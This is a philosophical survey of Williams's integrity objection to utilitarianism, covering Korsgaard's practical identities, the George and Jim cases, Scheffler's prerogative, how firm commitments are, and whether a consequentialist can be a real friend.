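People can lose or give up their particular identities, as when a nurse retires or a Catholic leaves the Church. Korsgaard argued that nobody can give up the need for some practical identity, because a reflective animal cannot act without reasons and these identities supply them. So part of the reason for living up to any identity comes from being human. If a nurse thinks it matters that she is a good nurse, she must think it matters that people like her have something to live by, and so she values her own humanity.

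Korsgaard used this argument against philosophers who stress belonging to a particular community. A man who argues that life is meaningless without ties to a family and a nation is making a plea for all human beings, as animals that need such ties, rather than speaking as a member of his own family. He has already taken up a wider identity than the ones he set out to defend.

He may still value only his own humanity. Korsgaard admitted that consistency cannot force anyone further, since I can grant that your humanity matters to you, as mine does to me, without taking your needs as reasons for me. To go further, she relied on Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could in principle understand. She thought that reasons, like meanings, must be shareable. Suppose a stranger you are tormenting asks you to imagine changing places. You find that you would resent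 the treatment as well as dislike it, and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You would think so because you are a person, and the stranger is one too. You could escape the argument only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise, which nobody can do with a language they know.

This is the weakest step. Understanding someone's reason seems different from having that reason oneself. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but she doesn't share his reason. Korsgaard's point that we usually respond to each other's requests without needing a special motive describes ordinary life well, but a determined egoist can admit that he finds requests hard to ignore and still deny that he ought to heed them. Philosophers also disagree about what the argument would establish if it worked. On the reading in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective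 Value*, people are committed to valuing their identity as potential citizens of a kingdom of ends, Kant's term for a community of rational beings living under laws they could all accept, and not to valuing freedom in itself. Even then, a consequentialist could say that people who value humanity should promote it as much as they can. Korsgaard rejected that conclusion, but she needs a further argument against it.

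If the argument succeeds, moral identity has authority over a person's other identities. Someone who finds that one of her identities fundamentally conflicts with the value of humanity has to give it up. Korsgaard did not conclude that moral obligations win every conflict, or that other obligations disappear when they lose. When, to treat the victims of a train crash, a doctor breaks a promise to her son, she still has a mother's obligations and fails to meet one of them. This accounts for Agamemnon's regret better than Scheffler's theory does. Whatever his duties as a commander, Agamemnon failed Iphigenia as her father, and that left him less of a life to go back to.

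Korsgaard also thought that a commitment has to survive reflection at the moment of acting, and that being a useful disposition is not enough. In her example, a lawyer's rich client has left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy it. She would hate herself if she did, but she accepts Hume's view that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally undermine the system of justice. Destroying this will in secret would do nothing but good. Her scruple now looks to her like a feeling that doesn't apply to the case, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

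Railton's Juan is in a similar position, because he knows that his devotion to Linda is justified in general but not on the day of the extra trip. Korsgaard replies that we should ask whether each motive is justified as it arises. A lawyer who values humanity as Korsgaard describes would ask whether she could will that lawyers destroy valid wills whenever they disapprove of the heirs, and would find a reason against this particular act, not just against acts of its kind. Her commitment is therefore more secure than Juan's, if the moral argument behind it is sound.

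### The loyal Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection is about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and cares nothing for humanity in general. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he were weak. His experience is just like that of an honest person resisting a bribe. If obligations come from practical identities, he seems to have an obligation to commit murder.

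Wicked people who are true to themselves are awkward for anyone who admires integrity, but they are a bigger problem for Korsgaard because she derives obligation from integrity. She had come close to the problem herself when she discussed a knight who says he will be dishonoured unless he duels a man who insulted him. She accepted that the knight may be right, because his reputation is his identity and refusing the duel may diminish him just as telling a lie would.

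In her reply to Cohen, Korsgaard conceded that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, but argued that he has a deeper obligation to stop being a Mafioso. If he asked himself why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because he values himself as a human being who needs a way to live. By her earlier argument, this commits him to valuing other people's humanity, and so to giving up a role that requires him to kill them.

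*Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her in a similar way, attributing the Mafioso's conduct to inadequate reflection. A critic will ask how much reflection is enough. A Mafioso might think for years, read Korsgaard, find her argument about shared reasons unconvincing, and stay in the Mafia. If his staying is the only evidence that he has not reflected properly, the reply is circular.

Carla Bagnoli's reply in *The Mafioso Case* (2009) is more modest. She argues that an immoralist is not fully autonomous because proper reflection requires him to relate to other people as equals. But she thinks reason can only show him a change in his life that would make sense for him, not force him to be moral on pain of incoherence. A Mafioso who has to hide what he does from his daughter, for example, may see that he would gain something by being able to tell her. Her reply gives up Korsgaard's claim to an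 argument that binds everyone, but it is a more plausible account of how people leave the Mafia.

O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that Korsgaard's account is torn between rigorism and voluntarism. If the Mafioso's own endorsement creates his obligations, they seem as arbitrary as the endorsement. If a fixed moral identity cancels them whatever he endorses, his authority over himself has little effect on what he is obliged to do, and he may well feel that someone else's law is being imposed on him. Korsgaard needs his humanity to be more truly his own than his honour is, which he would deny.

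### Why be an agent?

In 2006 David Enoch raised a more general objection. Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that the foundations of ethics lie in what it is to act. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", someone who is very like an agent but does not aim at constituting himself. When Korsgaard tells him that he will not count as acting unless he unifies himself by principles, he replies that he is happy not to count. Similarly, the rules of chess determine how bishops move, but they give no reason to play chess rather than some other game. So Korsgaard seems to need a separate reason to be an agent, and her theory cannot supply it.

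Constitutivists often reply that we cannot opt out of agency. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, and even if he decided to end his life, he would be acting. But being unable to avoid something does not show that it has authority over us, just as a prisoner who cannot leave his cell may still wonder why he should care about its rules.

Two later replies do not depend on this. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that people on both sides have overestimated the objection because they have mistaken where agency's authority comes from. Some constitutivists had traced that authority to our inability to escape agency. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right as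 far as it goes, since a man can have good reasons to feed his children even if he had no good reason to have any.

Enoch's objection also matters less to the integrity objection than to the foundations of ethics. Williams was defending people who already have projects and care about acting on them, and none of them wants to be a shmagent. The Mafioso is a much more serious problem for Korsgaard because he cares about integrity as much as she does.

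### One identity too many

Korsgaard's theory seems well suited to the case of the man who can save only his wife. He is a husband, so her danger gives him a reason to dive in, and he doesn't need a principle about what husbands in general may do. Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, argues that Williams's worry still applies. If every obligation is a reaction to a threatened loss of identity, the husband saves his wife because he would otherwise lose his identity, and she might reasonably think this is no better than saving her out of duty. And if his marriage matters partly because he needs some identity or other, she might complain of "one identity too many".

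Moland prefers Harry Frankfurt's account. Frankfurt agreed that we need to love things, and that without anything to care about we would be so bored that our psychic survival would be at risk. But he thought that we do not choose what we love. Love sets the limits of what a person can treat as a reason, and reflection has to start from there. On Moland's reading, Korsgaard instead divides the person into a reflective self that chooses and a committed self that it governs. But if the committed self tries to live up to principles, it must be able to reflect, and then it seems to need a reflective self of its own, and so on without end.

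Moland also doubts that people change their commitments in the way this picture suggests. A doctor gives up medicine because of her hours, her children or what has happened to the health system, not because a self untouched by circumstances has reviewed her principles. Moland takes one of her cases from John Updike's novel *In the Beauty of the Lilies*, which opens with a clergyman who feels his faith leave him without deciding to give it up.

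Korsgaard can answer the complaint about motives. On her account, a hungry animal eats because it is hungry. It will die if it doesn't eat, which is a further reason to eat, but it does not know this and does not eat in order to go on being an animal. In the same way, the husband can dive in because his wife is drowning, although diving in is also how he remains the man he is. Korsgaard said only that our particular identities matter partly because we need them, which leaves room for the wife to matter to him in her own right. She also spoke of two selves to describe how a person relates to herself when she reflects, and Moland acknowledges that Korsgaard may not have meant this literally.

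The answer is less successful on the question of authority. Herman's husband accepted duty as a limit on what he would do for love. Korsgaard tells him that he set this limit himself by valuing anything at all. If he accepts her argument, he will not see morality as an outside demand on his marriage. But if he merely cannot find the mistake in it, he may feel more trapped than he did on Herman's account, because her argument implies that in resisting morality he is resisting himself.

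### Necessity without a single source

Korsgaard and Williams agree that there are things a person cannot do and remain who she is, and that these impossibilities are more than strong dislikes. They also agree that deciding what to do is different from finding out what is true. According to Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, Korsgaard repeatedly uses Williams's argument for this distinction, though he had directed it against Kant. Korsgaard and Williams disagree about where the impossibilities come from. Korsgaard traces them to every agent's need to be one person, and so thinks moral identity is the one that nobody can shed. Williams traces them to a particular person's character and history, and thinks morality is only one of their many possible sources. On Bagnoli's account, he thought complete unity neither feasible nor desirable. In his example, the painter Gauguin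 leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Korsgaard would have to say that if Gauguin wronged his wife and children, he was divided against himself, however wholeheartedly he painted, whereas Williams could say that he wronged them without being divided.

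## George and Jim: what is a person responsible for?

The replies to Williams are easier to compare when they are applied to the same two cases. George must decide whether to take the laboratory job, and Jim whether to shoot one captive to save the other nineteen. Venkatesh discussed George's choice in some detail, and Korsgaard discussed Jim's in an article written before *The Sources of Normativity*. In the table, "inferred" marks a verdict that follows from a philosopher's theory but that the philosopher may not have stated.

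| Reply | George | Jim | What he may think about while deciding | What is left of his commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | Should take the job if it does the most good, though the character he ought to have may lead him to refuse (inferred) | Should shoot (inferred) | Whatever a man of good character would think about, without adding up outcomes | All of it, as long as no other character open to him would do more good |
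| Venkatesh | Must take the job only if it does more good than his opposition would have done | Must shoot | Everyone's well-being, including his own loss | An aim he is always ready to reconsider, so not a commitment in Williams's sense |
| Scheffler | May refuse if the job would cost him enough (inferred) | Must shoot, unless the limit is very generous (inferred) | Anything, because the rule limits only what he does | All of it within the limit; beyond it, he must act against it |
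| Ashford | Must take the job if he owes that to other people (inferred) | Must shoot (inferred) | Whether his beliefs about his obligations are true | Only subjective integrity, if he is wrong to refuse |
| Herman | May refuse, and must if the research is itself wrong (inferred) | Must not shoot, unless the victim's consent changes this (inferred) | Whatever moves him, with duty as a limit | All of it |
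| Korsgaard | Must refuse if opposing such weapons is part of who he is (inferred) | May shoot a man who agrees to it; otherwise doubtful | What he and the captives could say to one another | All of it for George; Jim has still taken part in wronging a man |

### What George's refusal is worth

A utilitarian seems bound to send George to the laboratory. Venkatesh argues that this may be a mistake, because the usual calculation leaves out the good that George's opposition to these weapons would have done. Utilitarianism never requires the impossible, so if George cannot bring himself to sign the contract, he does nothing wrong by refusing. If he can sign, he will probably have to drop his opposition to do the work. That would distress him, since people suffer when they lose their sense of who they are. Other people would also lose whatever good he would have done at elections, on marches and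 in conversations about the subject, perhaps for decades.

Some invented figures illustrate how this could change the result. Suppose the job would bring George's household 60 units of good and his lack of zeal would spare other people 100 units of harm, a total gain of 160. Suppose also that losing his commitment would make George 40 units worse off and prevent him from doing 4 units of good a year for forty years. The total loss would be 200, so he ought to refuse.

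The argument fails if George can do the work and keep most of his opposition. Venkatesh thinks this is possible but unlikely, because George would hear more arguments for the weapons, could not easily campaign against them and would depend on them for his salary. The argument also fails if his campaigning achieves little. Other people will march whether or not George does, and a utilitarian counts only the difference he makes. If that is 1 unit a year instead of 4, taking the job is better by 80 units. Finally, the argument fails if the rival is so dangerous that keeping him out matters more than anything George could do on a march.

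Williams mentioned a similar effect in 1973, noting that taking the job might disqualify George from more useful work later. He complained that such guesses are usually very uncertain and that people demand less evidence for them when they support the conventional answer. His warning fairly applies to George's forty years of campaigning, but the harm his rival would do is no easier to estimate.

Railton can approve of George's character without any of this. George may be wrong to refuse and still be the kind of man he ought to be, as Juan was when he visited Linda. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams asked what it means to call an act "wrong" in such a case. It cannot mean that the man would have acted differently if he had deliberated better, because he deliberated as someone with his character does, and it is good that he has that character. Nor can it mean that parents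 should raise children who never make this mistake. Railton could answer that to call the refusal wrong is still to tell George something true, that people will suffer who need not have and that he has reason to regret this.

Scheffler's prerogative can permit George to refuse the job when Venkatesh's argument fails. Suppose again that his campaigning is worth only 1 unit a year, and that 10 of the household's 60 units go to George himself. Refusing then falls 80 units short of the best outcome, while taking the job would leave George 30 units worse off. Any M of 3 or more lets him refuse. But suppose he would be so relieved to see his wife rest and his children settle that the salary was worth 40 units to him. He would then sacrifice nothing by taking the job, and no value of M would let him refuse. His permission to stand by his principles therefore weakens as his family's relief matters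 more to him.

A Kantian does not need figures to assess George's choice. George's duty to help others gives him a reason to want the research to go slowly, but it does not oblige him to slow it by making weapons. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would be accepting a salary on a false promise. His duties to his wife and children are the strongest Kantian reason for him to reconsider the offer, but they would not justify the work if making such weapons is wrong in itself.

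Korsgaard's argument seems to require more, because George could not take the job and remain the man he values being. But Cummiskey doubts that her account of integrity excludes consequentialism. Korsgaard denies that the point of an action is to produce something, and holds that an action is justified when there is a good reason to do that act for that purpose. Cummiskey grants this and asks why promoting the good could not be the principle that unifies a person. If everyone adopted this principle, more good would come about, so her plan would not defeat itself as the false promiser's does. If he is right, a George who lived by that principle could take the job and keep his integrity. Korsgaard's theory would then protect the actual George because of the identity he happens to have.

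### What the captives can agree to

Consequentialists find Jim's case easier, because nothing he could lose compares with nineteen lives. Williams complained that it is too easy for them. Lenman (2004), in *Utilitarianism and Obviousness*, replied that utilitarians can explain why the answer is not obvious, since it follows from utilitarianism, which is not obviously true. This answers Williams's complaint, but it doesn't explain why someone who is sure that Jim should shoot may still think it a terrible thing for him to have to do.

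Some opponents of utilitarianism try to escape the dilemma by asking why Jim should trust the captain to keep his word. Williams called this kind of argument a cop-out. If Jim shoots one man and the captain shoots the others anyway, twenty men die, just as they would have if Jim had refused. Judged by outcomes alone, shooting is therefore the better choice as long as there is some chance that the captain will keep his word.

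Under Scheffler's rule, the answer depends on how much Jim would suffer from shooting. Suppose a life is worth 1,000 units and shooting a bound man would cause Jim 500 units of lasting torment. Refusing would then be 18,500 units worse than shooting, so he must shoot if M is 10 but may refuse if M is 37 or more. The M of 50 that let a man keep his $10,000 while a stranger died would also let Jim refuse. If Jim were callous and would suffer only 10 units, he would have to shoot unless M were at least 1,899. Neither result depends on Pedro's role.

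Kantians cannot settle the matter by counting, and Korsgaard does not believe that reasons can be added up across people. She thinks that what Jim may do depends partly on what the captives want. She points out that Williams describes them as begging Jim to accept, but that he plays this down by saying they are "obviously" doing so.

On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, I treat someone as a mere means if I treat him in a way he could not possibly consent to. She imagines the oldest captive stepping forward, asking Jim to shoot him and forgiving him in advance. His consent doesn't make the killing good, and he has still been wronged, since he never agreed to stand in front of a firing squad. But Jim and the captives have to regard Pedro and the captain as forces of nature, and in the "smaller moral world" left to them, this man consents. Korsgaard then imagines that the captives are pacifists who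 would rather die than have an innocent man commit violence for their sake, and who ask Jim to go home and tell people what happened. Refusing now looks much more attractive. Jim could still shoot one of them to save the rest, but she thinks that would be somewhat paternalistic.

Krueger, in *Moral Proofs Revisited*, finds it surprising that a professed Kantian apparently allows Jim to shoot at all, and argues that the view behind this fails. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, objects to consent tests in general because they give counter-intuitive and un-Kantian results even in fairly simple cases. She traces the mistake to Kant's example of the false promise, which involves a duty that is sensitive to consent. A lender who knows he will not get his money back can still choose to make it a gift. It is less clear that a captive can release Jim from the duty not to kill him, especially for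 Kant, who thought people may not end their own lives to escape misery.

Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends a test that depends on both the agent and the other person's actual consent. On such a test, the man's agreement would presumably not be enough, because Jim would also have to be unwilling to shoot him without it. If Jim had already decided to shoot somebody and was just glad when a volunteer appeared, he would still be using the volunteer merely as a means.

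It is also hard to say what would count as consent in that square. Korsgaard cites Onora O'Neill's view that the best test is whether a person had a real opportunity to say no. The old man can refuse Jim, but he has no way to refuse dying that morning. Before Jim chooses, the captives as a group have a strong reason to agree, since the offer raises each man's chance of survival from zero to nineteen in twenty. Once Jim has chosen, the man he picked gains nothing from the offer. A volunteer is therefore the best case for a Kantian who wants to let Jim shoot. If nobody volunteers, the captives' general pleading does not show that the man Jim picks has consented.

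### Does it matter whose project does the harm?

Most of these verdicts do not depend on Pedro's being a person, which Williams thought was the central mistake. In his half of his book with Smart, he argued that Pedro's killing of twenty people is an outcome of Jim's refusal only in the very weak sense that Pedro would not have done it if Jim had accepted. Pedro would also not have done it if the villagers had never protested, yet nobody would call the massacre theirs. Williams cared most about whose project the killing belonged to.

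On Venkatesh's reading, people are specially responsible for actions that their own projects direct. If Jim refuses, the deaths serve the captain's aim of frightening protesters, which Jim does not share. But if Jim accepts, the one death serves the captain's aim too, so the killing is not fully Jim's either. This may help explain why Williams thought the distinction had less force in Jim's case than in George's. Jim would do one dreadful thing under pressure from someone else, whereas George would work on chemical weapons every day. George could say that his own aim was only to slow the research, but he would still have to do the work well enough to keep his job.

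Woodard (2007), in *What Pedro could do*, thinks that act utilitarians go wrong mainly by failing to appreciate the significance of Pedro's agency, whereas the usual diagnosis focuses on Jim's. Pedro could put down his rifle, but a utilitarian treats his shooting as a fixed fact. Woodard also thinks that a good theory should explain both Jim's reason for shooting and his reason for refusing. The focus on Pedro is useful because it explains why Jim can resent the choice itself, but it is less helpful about what Jim should do when Pedro plainly won't put down the rifle.

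According to *Preliminary objection to Williams*, John Harris (1974) and Nancy Davis (1980) both argued against Williams that there is nothing wrong with negative responsibility itself. Harris made the criticism in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity*, the year after Williams's essay appeared. Ordinary moral thinking gives them some support. If a woman sees a man slip poison into a glass and says nothing, the fact that the poisoning was his project hardly excuses her.

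Williams could accept this example, because he agreed that Jim cannot simply ignore the captives. He only has to deny that a harm that comes through someone else counts exactly as much as one's own act. *Preliminary objection to Williams* defends him differently, by taking his real target to be the utilitarian demand that George view the matter impartially, even though from his own standpoint he cannot take part in the research. This protects Williams from Harris and Davis, but it no longer explains why other people's projects should matter, because an impartial calculation would be just as foreign to George if he had no rival.

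Suppose Jim faces a similar choice with no soldiers involved. Twenty men are trapped in a flooding mine, and he can free nineteen only by setting off an explosion that will kill the twentieth, who would otherwise drown with the rest. Railton, Venkatesh, Scheffler and Ashford have no basic reason to judge this differently from the original case. Herman probably has none either, because her limit concerns what Jim does to the man he kills. Korsgaard already asks Jim and the captives to treat Pedro as a force of nature in the original case. Only Williams and Woodard give Jim an extra reason to hesitate there, because he would be doing the captain's work for him.

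Many people would find the mine case easier, which is some evidence that Williams was right, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. Williams thought the difference probably did not outweigh nineteen lives. It can more plausibly decide George's case, where taking the job would bring a modest and uncertain improvement. Korsgaard adds that talking someone out of an action and stopping him by force or tricks are merely two methods if all that matters is what we bring about, but the difference matters a great deal if morality is about how people treat one another. George can argue with his rival, or campaign to close the laboratory, without taking the rival's place.

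### Clean hands

Someone who refuses because the harm will at least not come through him can be accused of caring more about his own purity than about the victims. Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, described this as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. Williams replied in 1973 that anyone who makes this charge is asking Jim to treat his moral feelings as mere discomfort. He concluded that the charge accomplishes very little, because it cannot force a person to see his feelings that way, and a person who already does doesn't need to hear it. Utilitarians also cannot consistently rely on the thought that self-indulgence is dishonourable.

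Williams returned to the charge of self-indulgence in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. If the charge means only that Jim failed to do the most good, it adds nothing to the utilitarian's original complaint. So it must be about a particular motive, which Williams identified as concern with one's own image. One man defies the general good because he loves Isolde, and another because he sees himself as a great Tristan. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of displaying it. Utilitarians can have this fault too. A man who, for the sake of general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him may care less about other people than about being the sort of person who cares about everyone.

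Integrity seems especially open to the charge of self-indulgence, since it looks like a concern with oneself. Williams replied that integrity is admirable but is not a motive, and perhaps not a virtue at all. A person shows it by acting from the motives that are most deeply his, and those motives are about other things. George refuses because of what chemical weapons are, not in order to have integrity. Likewise, "not through me" does not name a motive. The person who says it may be afraid of being contaminated, too proud to let anyone manipulate him, or unable to contemplate shooting a bound man. Williams thought pride alone would be an inadequate reason when innocent lives were at stake.

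This answers the charge as Williams understood it. But a utilitarian can drop the accusation about motives and still say that nineteen people will die because Jim refused, even if his reasons were pure. Williams acknowledged that utilitarians would continue to dispute Jim's right to refuse.

He also suggested that a charge of self-indulgence is weaker if the person himself suffers greatly for his principles. A man who dies bravely in a misguided cause may be foolish, but few would call him self-indulgent. George does suffer for his refusal, but so do his wife and children, and his wife does not share his objection. She at least has some reason to care about his integrity, as Williams noted, whereas the captives properly have no reason to care about Jim's. If Jim refuses, almost all the harm falls on the captives, who have begged him to accept.

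## Can a commitment be conditional and still be firm?

Most philosophers who have answered Williams let George keep his opposition to chemical weapons, but only conditionally. Railton's Juan would change his life if he thought it morally indefensible. Herman's husband would not dive in if that were wrong, and Scheffler lets people favour their projects only up to a limit. Even Korsgaard, for whom commitments are part of what a person is, expects people to give up any that conflict fundamentally with the value of humanity. Anyone who shares Williams's worry will suspect that a conditional commitment is only a strong preference. Whether they are right depends on what makes a commitment firm, and philosophers have described at least three kinds of firmness.

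### Unthinkable acts, excluded reasons and robust conduct

Suppose a journalist has promised a source never to reveal his name, and a rival newspaper offers her money for it. She may not see selling the name as something she could do. In *Moral Incapacity*, Williams (1993) discusses what we mean when we say, usually in praise, that somebody could not do such a thing. We mean more than that the person shouldn't or won't do it.

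Williams conceded that moral incapacities are seldom absolute. If having one meant that a person would never knowingly do the act, a pessimist could say that nobody has any, because "ingenious coercion or brutal extremity" can almost always bring a person to do it. Williams asked only that a moral incapacity be "proof against rewards". George would turn down the laboratory job even at twice the salary. If he took it because someone was holding a gun to his wife's head, nobody would conclude that he had never really opposed chemical weapons.

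So Williams's committed people also have a breaking point, but unlike Juan, they have not accepted in advance that certain moral considerations should make them change their lives. George can predict that he would sign to save his wife without having made her safety a condition of his opposition, just as a soldier may know that he would talk under torture without having decided when he ought to talk.

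The journalist may instead be able to consider the offer but not count the money as a reason. T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism Ashford examined, thought that obligations exclude some reasons in this way. On his view, slight inconvenience is no reason to break a promise, rather than a weak reason that the promise outweighs. He too had an example about a rich uncle, in which a man who badly needs money for his life's project has no reason to hasten the death of his happy uncle of seventy-three, or even to hope he has a heart attack. Scheffler's rule weighs the nephew's gain against the uncle's loss, while Scanlon does not count the gain at all.

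A commitment may also exclude some reasons from consideration. A judge with integrity does not weigh the size of a bribe or how much famine relief it would buy. But a commitment can exclude some reasons and still allow others. The journalist may ignore the money but still reconsider if a stranger will die unless she gives up the name.

Scanlon also used friendship to attack what he called the teleological view of value. Hurka explains in *Value and Friendship* (2014) that, on this view, only states of affairs have value and the only appropriate response to value is to promote it. Someone who valued friendship purely in this way would have no objection to dropping one friend to make two.

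On a third account, the journalist is firm if she would keep the secret in a wide range of circumstances. Philip Pettit developed this idea in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) and restated it in *Restating the claims* (2018), a reply to commentators. Loving me involves caring for me, just as honesty involves telling the truth and respect involves restraint. But you love me only if you would also care for me in many circumstances that have not arisen, including very unlikely ones. You would have to go on caring if, like Jack in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, I turned out to have a name you disliked. You need not do so when something more important intervenes, or when illness or another obstacle prevents you.

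Pettit thinks we can reasonably care about circumstances that will almost certainly never arise, because we want more from other people than a low probability of harm. We get vaccinated to make illness less probable. When the danger depends on another person's will, we also want security, which is why we are glad of the law's protection even among good-natured neighbours. It may already be very unlikely that my partner would leave me if I gained weight, but I still have reason to be glad that my weight is irrelevant to someone who loves me. Pettit thinks love has this effect because a loving person deliberates differently and leaves some options "off the menu".

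In Pettit's account, then, all three kinds of firmness go together, but a commitment can have some without the others. The journalist might keep the secret in every circumstance because she is terrified of a lawsuit. Someone else might find betrayal unthinkable only because nobody has ever tempted her, and give way the first time someone does. *On Love's Robustness* (2018) argues that robust care is neither necessary nor sufficient for love. It might not be sufficient because a conscientious nurse would look after a patient in almost any circumstances without loving him.

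Railton's remark that "strength is not the same as structure" concerns whether the other person gives me reasons directly, as Linda's unhappiness does for Juan. A conditional commitment can have that structure and still be weak, so Railton also had to address strength. He thought that a relationship highly vulnerable to the least change would be closer to infatuation than to affection. He also argued that a consequentialist can approve of commitments "sturdy enough" that people will sometimes refuse to give them up, even when they know that refusing produces less total good.

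Juan's devotion is robust in Pettit's sense, because he would visit Linda in many circumstances, including some in which he ought to stay at home. But unlike Scanlon's promise-keeper, he does not exclude competing reasons. On his own theory, the good that Oxfam could do with his fare is a stronger reason than his reason for visiting, even though it does not move him. Nor does he find it unthinkable to live otherwise, since he can explain to his friend why he lives as he does. The question is whether robustness is enough to make his commitment firm.

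### Ending a friendship

Philosophers have debated this question mainly through the example of friendship, and *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* (Woodcock 2010) reviews the dispute. In 1987 William Wilcox argued that it is psychologically impossible to combine Railton's counterfactual condition with the personal commitment that friendship requires. In 1991 Neera Badhwar argued, more strongly, that the two are logically inconsistent, because a consequentialist ultimately justifies her friendships by what they produce and so cannot see her friends as ends in themselves. Railton's distinction between structure and strength partly answers both objections, since a person can have an ultimate justification for her friendships and still respond directly to her friends.

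Railton located the problem of alienation in Juan's motives, so he moved the consequentialist standard out of them and into a disposition that governs which relationships Juan keeps. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argued that this disposition is itself the source of the problem, because kinds of relationship differ partly in their governing conditions, the conditions under which people would begin or end them.

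Cocking and Oakley compared the consequentialist with an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to help his career. He has trained himself to help the professor without thinking of his own gain, but he is disposed to end the friendship once it stops serving his ambition. The consequentialist has a nobler purpose, but in their view she too puts a condition on her friendships that real friends do not.

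In *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998), Elinor Mason accepts that someone who is ready to end friendships whenever they cease to be optimal is an alienated friend. She argues that if real friendships are worth having, a consequentialist should therefore acquire the disposition that makes them possible, which she calls a pro-friendship disposition. Someone with this disposition does not end a friendship because a better use of her time has turned up. She applies Railton's condition only to the disposition as a whole, and would abandon it only if having friends at all did more harm than good. Mason's example is Sam, who should give up friendship altogether because he has contracted a disease that makes him aggressive, violent and a pathological liar.

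Mason's account gives friends a great deal of security, perhaps too much. Robert Card objected in 2004 that on this account I could not leave a friend who was drawing me into crime and drug use, even if I could do nothing to help him, unless I gave up having friends. Woodcock adds the case of a friend with money troubles who asks me to help him embezzle from innocent investors. Plainly I should be able to refuse, and end the friendship if necessary, while keeping my other friends.

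Matthew Tedesco defended Mason in 2006 by arguing that such relationships lack the love and respect that make friendship valuable, so a pro-friendship disposition would not cover them. Woodcock finds this too convenient, because people often depend emotionally on friends who are not admirable. In 2008 Candace Upton proposed that character traits depend on context, so a consequentialist could be a loyal friend without being a loyal accomplice. Card himself thought consequentialists could have friends, and Card (2004) argued that their critics oversimplify what consequentialists value, misunderstand how they reason or put too much weight on friendship. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, had gone further, claiming that consequentialism encourages reasonable people to be "tremendously good friends".

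Card's example shows that a sensible friend needs some conditions, but it does not help the consequentialist much. I can end a friendship with someone because he is an embezzler, without asking whether the friendship is the best use of my time. Cocking and Oakley objected to a different condition, that a friendship should continue only if nothing better is available.

### Conditions a friend can welcome

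Some conditions make a friendship more secure. Scanlon imagined a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney for you if you needed one. He thought you should find this unnerving, since the friend evidently does not believe that people have a claim to their own organs and leaves yours alone only because he likes you. Scanlon held that a friendship worth having includes respect for people's moral claims, so a friend who refuses to rob a stranger for you has not failed you. That respect also protects you if his affection fades.

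Purdy (2023), in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism*, doubts that enough of friendship remains if it never gives anyone a reason to act immorally. A strict enough morality might then leave room only for what she calls okay friendship, such as choosing to volunteer at the same time as a friend instead of a stranger. She holds that good friends need to know that morality will sometimes give way to them.

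Purdy tests this with two cases. In the first, a stranger, Abby, is about to lose a kidney and your friend Bruce is about to break a leg, and you can prevent only one of these accidents. You would have to help Abby if Bruce were a stranger too, but since he is your friend, you may plausibly help him instead. In the second case, your friend will die unless you take a kidney from a stranger, and you may not take it. Friendship therefore makes a difference in the first case, where your friend could only break a leg, but not in the second, where he could die. Purdy argues that Scanlon reports our intuitions about these cases without explaining them. A contractualist could answer that in the first case you would only be failing to prevent a stranger's loss, while in the second you would be causing it. But the contractualist would then have to explain why this difference matters so much, which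 defenders of ordinary morality have found hard.

In their Oxford Handbook chapter, Baker and Maguire describe a friendship that depends on the impartial good. In the days before long-distance communication, an epidemiologist with rare training may have to move overseas indefinitely and at short notice. Her friend knows this. They will not buy a house together, but they enjoy each other's company a couple of times a month, help each other out and share good and bad news. Baker and Maguire think this can be a valuable, committed friendship, though not one of the closest kind.

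The epidemiologist's friend can accept this condition because both of them know about it and only an outbreak would take the epidemiologist away. But a consequentialist might leave her friend for any better use of her time, and she nearly always has one.

### How often to reconsider

Consequentialists can reply that they need not keep looking for a better use of their time. Woodcock thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. A consequentialist who often asks whether her friendships are worth keeping will become someone who can't have them, but one who hardly ever asks may knowingly stay loyal when loyalty does great harm. Woodcock recommends something in between, though he admits it is hard to say how often she should ask. He thinks the problem can be solved mathematically in principle but is enormously complicated in practice.

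A toy calculation shows what a solution would look like. Suppose that each time someone reviews a friendship, the distrust this creates costs 4 units of good. There is a one-in-ten chance each year that the friendship will turn harmful, and a harmful friendship does damage at a rate of 360 units a year until the next review. With n evenly spaced reviews a year, the average delay before she notices is 1/(2n) years, so the expected yearly cost is:

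C(n) = 4n + (0.1 × 360)/(2n) = 4n + 18/n

She loses 22 units with one review a year, 17 with two, 18 with three, and 49.5 with monthly reviews. She should therefore reconsider her friendships twice a year, though her friends would probably object.

A person whose conscience works like Pettit's bodyguard would do better against embezzlers. She never schedules a review, but stops to think as soon as a friend asks for something alarming. Nothing alarming happens in a harmless friendship that merely takes money and time away from strangers who need them more, so she would not stop to think about it. A Kantian like Herman can accept that, since small gains elsewhere do not make it wrong to spend an evening with a friend, but the evening is wrong by an act consequentialist's own standard.

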